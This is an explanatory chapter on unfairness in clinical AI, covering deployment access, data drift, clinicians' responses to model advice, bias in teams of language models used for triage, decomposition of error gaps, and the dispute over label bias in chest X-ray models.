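To find out whether a gap between groups comes from model building, a developer can keep the patients, the label and the test set fixed and change one choice at a time. The developer can vary the type of model, the loss function, whether race is an input, and whether groups are pooled or modelled separately, then compare each model at several thresholds. If the gap changes a great deal, these choices contribute to it. If the gap is much the same in every reasonable model, the cause more likely lies in the data or the label, or the disease may be harder to predict in one group.

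The comparison should list, for each group, how many ill patients each model finds and how many well patients it flags, because the gap alone doesn't show whether it narrowed only because results got worse for the better-served group (levelling down). A developer would need a good reason to choose the model with the larger gap when two models have similar overall accuracy. The developer of a stroke model could have picked XGBoost over the random forest for its slightly higher accuracy (0.913 against 0.907) without learning that its gap was eight times as large.

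Small groups make these comparisons unreliable. With 50 ill patients in a group, a measured sensitivity of 60% could mean a true sensitivity anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Training each model several times from different random starting points shows how much its results vary by chance, but it can't make up for too few patients in the test set. Someone who tries a hundred models will find one that looks fair by luck, so the chosen model needs a second test on patients whose data weren't used to choose it, preferably at the hospital that will use it.

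All the candidate models learn from the same label, so comparing them cannot reveal a flaw in that label, such as using cost as a proxy for health need.

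## Deployment: who is reached and how staff respond

A model can perform equally well for every group in testing and still leave one group worse off once hospitals use it. This is deployment unfairness. In the earlier example, each group had 300 ill patients and the model flagged 270 people in each, but staff acted on only two thirds of the alerts for group B. A group can also lose out because its hospitals never get the tool, or because the patients, record systems or equipment there differ from those in the test.

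### Which hospitals have the tools

The best figures on access come from a yearly survey of information technology in American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, which includes readmission scores and no-show predictions. The rate was 81% in urban hospitals and 56% in rural ones, and 90% among hospitals with the leading brand of electronic record and 50% among the rest. The widest gap was between independent hospitals and those that belong to a larger system. These two groups also differed in whether they checked the models on local patients.

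| | Independent hospitals | Hospitals in a larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Use predictive AI | 37% | 86% |
| Users that checked most or all models for accuracy | 41% | 76% |
| Users that checked most or all models for bias | 31% | 62% |
| Users that evaluated most or all models after launch | 38% | 62% |

About 11% of independent hospitals and 53% of the others use predictive AI and have checked most of it for bias (the first row multiplied by the third).

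Only about half of hospitals answered the survey, and their answers were self-reported. A fifth of users did not know whether anyone had checked their models for bias. A single comparison of false positive rates would count as a check. Money may not fully explain which hospitals check for bias. For-profit hospitals were much more likely to report checks (83%) than non-profit ones (55%), perhaps because a chain can check a model once for all its hospitals.

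An analysis of the previous year's survey appeared in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to McDill's (2025) summary, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, about 65% of 2,425 hospitals used predictive models, and of those, 61% had checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to check them. The study's lead author, Paige Nong, warns that poorer and rural hospitals buy models off the shelf, often designed for patients unlike their own. If so, these hospitals are the least likely to check their models locally, even though they have the greatest need to.

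In the newest figures, from 2025, 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The share using generative AI, mostly to write notes and messages, had more than doubled in a year to 77%. Hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were about 6 percentage points less likely to use AI than hospitals elsewhere with similar size, ownership and finances. Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, were 8 points less likely to use predictive AI but no less likely to use generative AI.

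*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* found that hospitals with weaker checks on predictive AI more often adopted generative AI early. Small hospitals could catch up in access to AI while falling further behind in evaluating it.

Going without a tool is a loss only if the tool helps. A hospital that couldn't afford the sepsis alert that Gichoya and colleagues describe probably lost very little. Hundreds of American hospitals had access to the alert. When the University of Michigan's hospital tested it, it flagged 18% of all inpatients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It caught 7% of the patients whose sepsis clinicians had overlooked. Where remote staff watched the alerts and kept calling the ward, nurses covered the video camera to stop the interruptions.

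Access can also be unequal among patients of the same hospital. Software that reads scans helps only people who get scanned, and *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* cites studies in which patients from racial and ethnic minorities were less likely to have diagnostic imaging, including prostate MRI. Non-White patients were also less likely to follow up after a scan happened to show a lung nodule, and even perfect detection would do little for a patient who never came back.

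Unequal access meets all three tests for a distinct source of unfairness. It harms patients however good the model is, it can be measured by counting who gets a prediction, and no improvement to the model would fix it. Unequal access differs from a poor choice of problem because the model already exists, so the remedy is to pay for, install and check that model.

### Other patients, other equipment, later years

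Distribution shift is a difference between the records a model was trained on and those it is used on. The hospital using the model may treat older patients, code diagnoses differently or use a different make of scanner. According to *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, common sepsis and readmission models perform differently even between facilities in the same health system.

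A drop in accuracy at deployment is unfair when it falls mostly on one group. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* combined 18 studies and found a high average AUROC of about 0.88. Accuracy fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone photographs, and it tended to be lower on darker skin. People who live far from a dermatologist may have only the smartphone version, so they would get less accurate diagnoses even if the software were equally accurate on all skin tones.

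Time can have the same effect as distance. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) provides the most thorough measurement, using 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. The researchers trained models on the 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models were based on a risk calculator that surgeons already use, and did not use race as an input. The researchers compared the models' performance for Black and white patients, and for women and men, in every quarter of the next ten years.

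At the start, the readmission model's sensitivity was already 14 points lower for women than for men, and the pneumonia model's was 18 points lower. Women had fewer complications, so using one threshold for everyone would produce some gap. Davis and colleagues were more interested in whether the gaps changed over time, and found that several did.

Updating the models sometimes narrowed the gaps between groups, sometimes widened them and sometimes made no difference. The team ran a second version of each model alongside the original and recalibrated it whenever its predictions drifted from actual outcomes for patients as a whole. They recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

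Updating a model can do harm. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk of complications for each of 900 men and 100 women. Better surgery then lowers the men's risk to 7%, while the women's stays at 10%. The overall rate is now 7.3%, so an update that matches the average prediction to the overall rate gives everyone 7.3%. The prediction for men is now nearly right, but the prediction for women, which was right before the update, is too low by more than a quarter. Someone who checked only the overall rate would miss this error, because the average prediction matches it exactly.

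No doctor used these models on patients, so the study measured errors rather than harm. Women made up only 9% of cases, so the figures for them are uncertain, and the team tested many measures without correcting for the number of tests. Still, ten years of national data are good evidence that a model can be fair at launch and later become unfair without anyone changing it.

Veterans' hospitals also routinely use a score that ranks more than five million patients by their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the score's positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over four years at the threshold that several veterans' offices use, resulting in 18,288 more false positives. Sensitivity stayed at about 48%.

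Much of this follows from how the score works. It always flags a tenth of patients, while the share who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so false positives had to rise. The Covid-19 pandemic can explain only part of the change. The positive predictive value had already fallen to 15.7% for outcomes measured in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning. Another 7,122 false positives came in the following year, when some sick people may have stayed away from hospitals. These figures are for all veterans together. If one group had avoided hospitals more than others, its false positives would have risen more without its members being any healthier.

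### Doctors with a fair model

Even when a model works equally well for everyone in a hospital, doctors still have to decide what to do with its advice. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, plus some trainees and other physicians. Participants saw photographs from a set of 364 covering 46 skin diseases. For each photograph, they typed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a model's suggestion and could add it to their list, make it their first choice or ignore it. The main analysis used the first ten diagnoses from the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who completed the task and passed an attention check.

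Without help, dermatologists included the right disease among their three guesses 38% of the time, and primary-care doctors did so 19% of the time. These rates are low partly because a single photograph gives much less information than an examination. Both groups were about 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin.

The model identified the right disease 47% of the time and was about equally accurate on all skin tones. On the eight main diseases, its suggestions raised the share of correct first choices from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But the accuracy gap between light and dark skin grew by 5 percentage points among the primary-care doctors, while it did not change significantly among dermatologists.

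Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin. The Lyme disease rash, for example, is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but may look brown, black or purple on dark skin. A generalist who has seen the rash only on light skin has little basis for accepting or rejecting the model's suggestion. In the same experiment, primary-care doctors who said that most or all of their patients were white were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin before they had any help.

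Patients with dark skin gained less from the model than other patients, but they probably still gained, since the average improvement among generalists was 9 points. A hospital that withdrew the tool would narrow the gap but leave everybody with worse diagnoses. Better training for generalists would be a more sensible response.

The experiment is also the clearest evidence that staff response is a separate source of unfairness. The model had no gap to correct, so an audit of the model alone would have found no problem, and neither more photographs nor a fairness penalty in training would have addressed the cause.

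### How the advice is worded

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people notice when a model's advice is biased. The 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

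One group of participants decided alone. The other four received advice from a language model that was either unbiased or deliberately trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice also came in two styles. One was a recommendation, such as calling for police help. The other either flagged the call as carrying a risk of violence or left it unflagged.

Clinicians who decided without recommendations from a biased model showed no sign of bias against African-American or Muslim men. Among clinicians who saw its recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. For example, a clinician who called the police for 30% of white men would do so for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The recommendations influenced people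 without clinical training at least as much.

With flags from the same biased model, the odds ratios for clinicians were 1.12 for race and 0.79 for religion, and neither differed significantly from 1. The result for religion is fairly convincing, but the result for race is less so because its 95% confidence interval (0.76 to 1.65) includes the effect found with recommendations.

Cautious wording removes some of the benefit of a good model along with some of the harm from a bad one. When the unbiased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of calling them were 2.74 times as high as when it did not. When it only raised a flag, the odds were 1.57 times as high. Layout also affects how doctors respond. Groh and colleagues found that doctors were 9 percentage points less likely to make the model's suggestion their first choice when the button for doing so came last of three instead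 of first.

Adam and colleagues started with a biased model, so their experiment shows how staff can pass on or stop a fault from an earlier stage, not how a new fault arises at deployment. They also stated race and religion explicitly in the text. A name, a voice or a face might have brought out biases that participants could suppress when reading those words.

Both experiments took place online, where a wrong answer hurt nobody. There is less evidence from real care, but doctors who could override the cost-based score for care programmes corrected little of its bias. The design of one randomised trial could show more. In *AI-enabled digital wound monitoring after cardiac surgery*, patients sent in information about their wounds from home, and an AI system helped decide which cases clinicians should review first. The researchers recorded how often clinicians agreed with that order, how long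 each patient waited for a review, who developed an infection, and who needed help to use the system.

The trial also compared the AI's errors on the lightest of six skin tones with its errors on the other five combined, which could hide a problem that affected only the darkest skin. It was a feasibility trial, meant to show whether a larger one would work, and such trials are usually too small to compare infections between groups.

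### Teams of language models

Hospitals are starting to get advice from language models as well as from risk scores. In the 2025 survey by Richwine and colleagues, 32% of hospitals had a chatbot for patients. Researchers are also testing language models for triage in emergency departments. Some have several models exchange responses about a case before producing a final answer, hoping that this will correct individual models' mistakes.

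Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether such discussion removes racial bias. They took 120 real emergency visits and wrote versions of each that were identical except for one word giving the patient's race. They gave these to teams, each made up of five copies of the same model. The copies first worked separately, rating the patient's urgency on the standard scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 and making decisions about tests, admission and pain relief. They then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing some of the other copies' answers, and a final step combined the results into one decision. The researchers used five models and four arrangements of who could see whose answers, which made 20 teams, and ran each team three times.

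In 57 of the 60 runs, the team rated the Black versions as more urgent on average than the white versions. The other three runs showed no difference. This is weaker evidence than 60 independent runs would be, because every run used the same 120 patients. But the direction was the same for models from five developers.

The differences were small. In one typical team, the two versions got different ratings in 29 of 360 comparisons, with the Black version rated more urgent in 23 and the white version in six. Averaged over all patients, the teams' gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. The teams' typical error, measured against hospital staff's ratings, was between 0.7 and 1 level, so the models' general inaccuracy posed a much greater risk to patients than this bias did.

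An ordinary subgroup audit would have missed this bias, because each model's average errors for the Black and white versions of the patients differed by no more than 0.034 of a level. The models' explanations would not have revealed it either. When the researchers had two of the models explain their decisions, none of the 1,983 explanations for decisions that differed between versions mentioned race. Each decision was defensible by itself, and the bias appeared only when someone compared two versions of the same patient. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering".

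They then tried several corrections.

| Change to the team | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Tell the final step to ignore race | At most about 0.02 of a level, in either direction |
| Hide race from the final step | At most about 0.02 of a level, in either direction |
| Ask every copy to correct its own bias | Wider in 17 of 20 teams |
| Hide race from every copy | No gap, with similar accuracy |

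The first two failed because the final step received the five copies' ratings, which already reflected the patient's race. The last necessarily worked because the versions became identical. Wang and colleagues prefer a more elaborate method that gives each copy a different version of the patient, so the comparison happens within the team. This reduced the internal gap by 67% to 94% when every copy could see all the others' answers, but the gap grew in three of the five models when each copy saw only the previous copy's answer.

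In this experiment, hiding race from everyone worked and was simpler than the elaborate method. The test cases differed in only one word, but the elaborate method might be useful when the notes contain other clues to race, such as a language or a neighbourhood.

By the tests for a distinct source, the bias comes from the models and not from their deployment, because each model favoured the Black version before any discussion began. Deployment still matters because a hospital might assume that a team is safer than its members. For every model, at least one arrangement left the gap as large as before or made it larger, though each arrangement narrowed it for at least one of the five models. A hospital therefore can't rely on tests of the single model, or on another hospital's experience with a different model.

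The models were also fairly modest, with freely available weights, and the researchers ran them on their own computers. The strongest commercial systems of 2026 may do better or worse.

### Whether greater urgency is a harm

In this case the group that is usually at a disadvantage got faster care, but Wang and colleagues argue that this is still a harm. Emergency staff and beds are limited, so rating one patient "urgent" unnecessarily makes another wait. Unneeded tests and admissions carry risks for the patients who get them. Care should also depend on what is wrong with patients rather than who they are.

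It would be about as accurate to say that the models took patients described as white less seriously. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than hospital staff had. For four of the five, the higher ratings brought the Black versions slightly closer to the staff's judgement, so the white patients, whom the models underrated a little more, might have the most reason to complain. Most teams also gave higher ratings to Hispanic and Asian versions than to white ones.

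The staff's ratings may be unfair too. Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely to get imaging in emergency departments. If triage nurses also tend to underrate how ill Black patients are, a model that tends to overrate it could offset some of their error.

As a correction, though, the shift would be poorly targeted. The models had no information about whether anyone had underrated a particular patient, so the patients whose ratings rose were not necessarily those whom staff had neglected. Most Black patients' ratings did not change. The size of the shift also depended on the model and the arrangement, so the next software update could remove or reverse it. A department that wants to correct for unfair triage would do better to measure the unfairness and set the correction openly.

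The shift does more harm when the department is full, because a slightly higher rating for one patient moves another back in the queue. On a quiet night, it barely affects other patients. To determine the harm, a hospital would need to know what happened to patients in each group while they waited, which an experiment with written cases cannot show.

### Comparing care before and after launch

To check for unfairness at this stage, the hospital can compare staff decisions and patients' outcomes in each group before and after it starts using the tool. It has to begin collecting these figures before launch because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. For example, it could record how many seriously ill patients in each group get treatment in time.

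| | Before launch | After launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| Group B | 45% | 55% | +10 points |

Both groups are better off, but the gap has grown from 5 points to 20. To find out why, the hospital needs to log, for each group, how many patients the tool scored, how many it flagged, how many alerts staff acted on, and how quickly they acted. If the tool scored fewer of group B's patients, the problem is access. If it scored them all but missed more of those who were ill, the cause may be a shift in the data or a fault from an earlier stage. If it flagged them and staff did not respond, the hospital should talk to the staff.

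Comparing figures from before and after the launch can mislead, since a new ward manager or a bad flu season could also change them. If the hospital introduces the tool one ward at a time, in random order, the wards still waiting show what would have happened without it. Accuracy measured after launch can also mislead because, as with the care programme that used the cost score, help that works can make a correct prediction look wrong, and later models may learn from that record.

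The gaps in the veterans' data changed, so one comparison is not enough. *KAISEN* (2026) notes that most audits examine a model at a single moment, and that fairness can get worse while overall performance looks stable. But monthly figures for a small group vary by chance, which makes a real change hard to spot.

KAISEN applies a method from statistical quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Each month, the hospital subtracts the expected gap from the observed gap, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out, while a small but persistent excess adds up. A lower limit catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. The paper describes its use of CUSUM as an initial probe, not a tool ready for hospitals.

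Someone also has to decide how to respond to an alarm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raises the question of whether and when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool, but gives no general answer. The choice is hard when the tool still helps everyone, as it does in the table above. Agreeing on a limit for pausing it will probably be easier before launch, when nobody depends on the tool yet.

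Small hospitals may never have enough patients for such monitoring and are the least likely to have staff to do it. Runquist proposes a tiered approach, with different expectations for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Several hospitals could also pool their figures, although that might hide a problem at one of them.

A hospital can also test a language model with paired cases that differ only in the stated race or sex, and compare the final decisions. It should test the whole system as staff will use it, and repeat the test after every update. Each case needs several runs because the same model can give different answers to the same text.

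## Tracing a measured gap to its stage

A hospital that logs every alert can find out whether a gap between groups arose before or after the model made its predictions. Many people who want to explain a gap have only a finished model, some test records and a higher error rate for one group.

Sometimes a measured gap is due to chance. When researchers test a model on several small groups, the best and worst results will differ even if the model works equally well for everyone. *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) examined a model that predicts glaucoma surgery. The model's sensitivity differed by 33 percentage points between groups defined by race and gender, but a comparison with randomly shuffled groups suggested that the gap was consistent with chance, given patients' other characteristics. Souligne and Subbian advise caution about this result because race and gender were only weakly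 associated with the outcome in their data.

### Noise, bias and variance

If the gap is real, a developer can try to split it into parts. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, write each group's average error as

error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias, in the narrow statistical sense used here, is the error that arises because the model's average prediction over many possible training samples differs from the best possible prediction. Variance is the error that arises because the prediction changes from one training sample to another.

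Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and everyone in a group has the same recorded features. The table measures error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual lengths of stay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual stays | Half 4 days, half 6 | Half 5 days, half 11 |
| Best possible prediction | 5 | 8 |
| Predictions from different training samples | Always 5 | Half the time 4, half the time 8 |
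| Noise | 1 | 9 |
| Bias | 0 | 4 |
| Variance | 0 | 4 |
| Total error | 1 | 17 |

In group B, every actual stay is 3 days from the best prediction, so the noise is 3², or 9. The model's average prediction is 6, which is 2 days too low, so the bias is 4. Each prediction is 2 days from that average, so the variance is also 4.

Each part has its own remedy. Training on more patients from group B would reduce the variance, removing up to 4 of the 16 points between the groups. A more flexible model could remove the 4 points of bias. Removing the other 8 points would require better features. If the people who stay 11 days live alone and are waiting for a place in a care home, recording who lives alone would let the model distinguish them from the rest.

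Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without new information can make the groups' errors equal only by adding bias or variance. A developer who insists on equal errors using only the existing features therefore has to make some people's predictions worse.

Outside a made-up example, the parts are hard to measure. A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on different samples of the records. Another method is to plot the error against the number of training patients, n, and fit a curve of the form

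error = αn^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A gap in δ will not close with more patients of the same kind, but δ contains both noise and any lasting bias. Comparing two types of model on the same data helps to separate the two, because the noise is the same for both models. Estimating noise directly is much less reliable. For men in a set of US census records, one method put the share of unavoidable errors in predicting income at 0.1% to 4%, and another at 10% to 19%.

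The medical test used notes on 25,879 intensive care patients in Boston to predict who would die in hospital. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the model was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. Some of the gaps between ethnic groups narrowed as the training set grew. To find where better features might help, the researchers sorted the notes by topic. Error rates across ethnic groups ranged from 12% to 30% among cancer patients and from 5% to 20% among heart patients. A hospital could start by looking for missing information about these patients, although the analysis doesn't identify what is missing.

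The method also assumes that the labels are right. Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their study. Suppose the hospital in the example wants to know how many days of care patients need, but group B's insurer stops paying after five days. Everyone in group B then goes home on day five, and the model learns to predict five. Noise, bias and variance are all zero for group B, so the model appears to work better for group B than for group A, even though half of group B needed 11 days.

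Random mistakes in the labels look like noise, so the analysis would lead the hospital to collect more features when it needs to correct its records instead.

### Rival explanations for the same images

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* deals with wrong labels by asking what caused the data. It divides the content of a medical image into signs of disease and signs of the patient's group. A dataset is unbiased if, once the signs of disease are known, the signs of group give no further information about the label:

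P(label | disease signs) = P(label | disease signs, group signs)

The equation can fail when the groups differ in disease rate, appearance or labelling. For example, software that extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports may do worse in one language than in another.

These causes can produce identical data. Suppose a faint shadow carries the label "pneumonia" in 40% of group A's X-rays and 20% of group B's. A good model should use this difference if the shadow is more often an old scar in group B, but ignore it if radiologists missed half of group B's pneumonia. Telling the two cases apart requires knowledge from outside the images and labels, such as how the clinic makes its diagnoses.

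Testing the model on a random part of the same dataset doesn't reveal labelling errors, because that part has the same kinds of errors. The primer includes a proof that removing group information the model would otherwise use can never improve its predictions on such a test. A developer who chooses models by test accuracy will therefore tend to keep one that has learned the labelling errors.

### Mislabelling a quarter of one group's cases

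The harm from wrong labels also depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart, which the primer calls subgroup separability. The researchers measured it by training models to predict each patient's group from the image. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for sex in one set of retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in one set of chest X-rays.

They then took eleven combinations of dataset and group, and relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. For each combination, they trained ten disease models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, and tested them all on the original labels. Where separability was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above that, accuracy fell for the mislabelled group, more so as separability rose, but mostly did not fall for the other group.

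For example, suppose two groups of equal size have the same signs on their images and a true risk of 60%, and a hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Mislabelling a quarter of group B's cases as negative lowers its recorded risk to 45%. A model that can tell the groups apart predicts 60% for group A and 45% for group B, so group B goes untreated. If the model can't tell them apart, it predicts 52.5% for everyone, and both groups get treatment.

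In this calculation, either correcting the labels or hiding the patient's group would get group B treated, so the harm can't be divided between the labels and the model's ability to recognise the group. Correcting the labels is the better remedy, because hiding the group spreads the error across everyone. Patients in both groups with a true risk of 55% would have a predicted risk of 48% and go untreated.

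All six combinations with separability above 0.9 were chest X-rays, and all five below 0.9 were skin or retinal photographs, so some other difference between these kinds of image could explain part of the result.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

Researchers have been arguing since 2021 about what causes a gap in underdiagnosis rates in AI models that read chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and together, to predict "no finding", the label for an X-ray without signs of disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model classified as healthy.

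In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and people with Medicaid, public insurance for low-income Americans. It was higher for Hispanic women than for white women. The NIH collection was an exception, with the highest rates among men and people over 80, though the figure for people over 80 is based on few images.

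The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. If the models had merely been less accurate for these groups, they would have made more errors of both kinds, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing underserved patients. They acknowledged that the labels came from clinical records and might already contain the same bias.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the study could not establish this. Disease may instead have been more common in some groups than in others. In the CheXpert collection, 7% to 9% of women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. A model that learns that younger women are more often healthy will give them lower scores for disease. With one threshold for everyone, it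 will miss more of the younger women who are ill and raise fewer false alarms, even if every label is correct. This is the same pattern the 2021 study found.

The other possible explanation is faulty labels, which make the test itself unreliable. Suppose the records list 25 of 100 ill patients in a group as healthy. A fair model that recognises all 100 as ill will seem to raise 25 false alarms, while an unfair model that repeats the records' mistakes will seem perfect. The test therefore can't certify a model as fair or unfair. But faulty labels alone don't explain the 2021 result, because a fair model would have shown too many false alarms in the underserved groups, and the actual models showed fewer.

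Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) made a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. They argued that researchers should rule out other differences between patients before attributing a gap to the patients' group.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If disease rates differ, a developer can reweight the training data or adjust the thresholds. If the labels are wrong, Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images may be the only effective remedy. Adjusting thresholds to equalise errors measured against wrong labels could make matters worse.

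*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the 2021 study, checked the labels by having a radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that software had labelled "no finding". The label was right for only 64.1% of them. Its accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it was worst for patients over 80. The software's errors therefore probably don't explain the racial gap, but with about 200 reports for each combination of sex and ethnicity, the check could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

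The radiologist saw only the reports, so the check could not detect a disease that the original radiologist had overlooked. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) addresses this problem more directly by having eight radiologists assess 500 patients. They disagreed about equally often in each group, apart from differences by age, so the study concludes that label noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the gaps. But the eight radiologists could all have missed the same subtle signs. The study also found that disease rates differ by race, with an enlarged heart in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of white patients.

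Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 chest X-ray models for *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, the largest recent study. They used nine existing image-reading networks to detect 13 findings, and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. No model ranked patients significantly less well in one racial group than in another. But at a single threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race for 107 models at the Boston hospital and 54 in the CheXpert data from the other hospital. The median difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding in Boston, and 6 in CheXpert.

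Age and X-ray angle did not fully account for this. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age at the same hospital, X-rayed from the same angle, the difference remained significant in 88 models. The same pattern appeared in models whose image-reading network had trained on racially balanced data and in models whose network was untrained, so a shortage of images from some groups is an unlikely explanation. The groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, which suggests that their scores were lower overall.

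Lower scores could come from less disease or from more missed diagnoses in the records, and Lotfinia and colleagues say their tests do not identify the cause. They also warn that a non-significant result does not prove equality. In the Boston data, an AUROC difference of less than about 0.08 would typically not have been significant.

The case that the models are worse at reading underserved patients' images has therefore weakened since 2021. Differences in disease rates and mistakes by the original radiologists both remain possible explanations for the gap. The gap could harm patients whichever explanation is right. An ill young woman whom the model labels healthy may wait longer for care, even if the model missed her only because most women her age are well.

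### Shortages, wrong labels and proxies together

Researchers can know what caused a gap if they add the faults to the data themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues did this with seven datasets, two of them medical, in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (2025). They removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, or varied how strongly the features revealed group membership. (They call features that reveal group membership proxies, which is different from a proxy for health need.) They left the test data unaltered. The table gives the resulting gap in sensitivity, in percentage points.

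| Change to the training data | Chest X-rays, women and men | Skin photographs, dark and light skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9 |
| Disadvantaged group removed entirely | 6 | 11 |
| 20% of its positive cases labelled negative | 9 | 16 |
| All of its positive cases labelled negative | 48 | 28 |

Mislabelling a fifth of women's positive X-rays did more harm than leaving women out of training altogether. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasised underrepresentation, but they still urge developers not to neglect it.

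The study ranks shortages and wrong labels individually and also tests some pairs of faults. It tests proxies only in combination with wrong labels, and they amplified the effect of those labels. In census data on income, removing the features most closely related to gender, one at a time, weakened the effect of the wrong labels. This result supports the idea of subgroup separability. The test also avoids the earlier experiment's weakness because it compares versions of the same dataset.

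The other pair gave a less certain result. In six of eight comparisons, leaving the disadvantaged group out produced a smaller gap than including it with 20% of its positive cases mislabelled. Most of these differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, and chest X-rays were one of the two exceptions. This evidence is too weak to justify excluding women from a hospital's training data.

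The ranking may also depend on the task. The skin models only had to decide whether an image showed a tumour (benign or malignant). Groh and colleagues, using the same photographs, found that models did best on the skin types they had trained on, so a shortage of images of a skin type may matter more when a model has to recognise particular diseases. Wrong labels in real records may also be less one-sided than those in this experiment, which always marked ill patients as healthy.

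Ceccon and colleagues also propose measures for detecting each fault without clean test data. To detect wrong labels, for example, they compare how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group. In nearly all their tests, each measure changed with the fault it was meant to detect and stayed fairly steady under the others. This is good evidence that the faults have distinguishable effects when researchers introduce them deliberately. In ordinary data, the same result might come from a disease that is harder to recognise in one group, and Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell corrupted data from accurate records of a real difference.

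### When decisions become training data

All these methods examine a dataset at one moment. Once a model is in use, the decisions it influences help create the next dataset, so a fault introduced at deployment can end up in that dataset's labels.

Suppose two groups are the same size and equally ill, and half of the tests given to each group find disease. Because of past neglect, the old records show 60 cases in group A and 40 in group B. The hospital has 200 tests for the coming year and divides them in proportion to predicted cases. Group A gets 120 tests, which find 60 cases, and group B gets 80, which find 40. The new records match the prediction, so the hospital divides the tests the same way every year.

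The original neglect may have ended long ago, but the gap it left in the records will never close on its own. If the hospital favours the group with more predicted cases even more strongly, giving group A 140 tests, the next records will show 70 cases in group A and 30 in the other group, and the gap will grow.

Someone who examines the latest records will find unequal testing and may call it a fault in the labels. Correcting the labels once will help the current model, but the next records will be wrong again if the hospital keeps using its records to decide whom to test. Changing how tests are allocated would not, alone, correct the old labels in the training data, so the hospital has to do both. Testing some randomly chosen patients would help it see that the groups are equally ill.

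There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in health care. Chen, Johansson and Sontag mention feedback loops as a subject for future research, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that models may magnify existing biases in care, but neither team followed a hospital over time.

### One social cause or several faults

Feedback makes the stages look less like a sequence and strengthens an old objection: poverty, racism and unequal access to care act at every stage, so dividing their effects into technical faults makes a political problem look like a technical one. A team could fix a label, rebalance a dataset and adjust a threshold without asking why the same patients were repeatedly disadvantaged.

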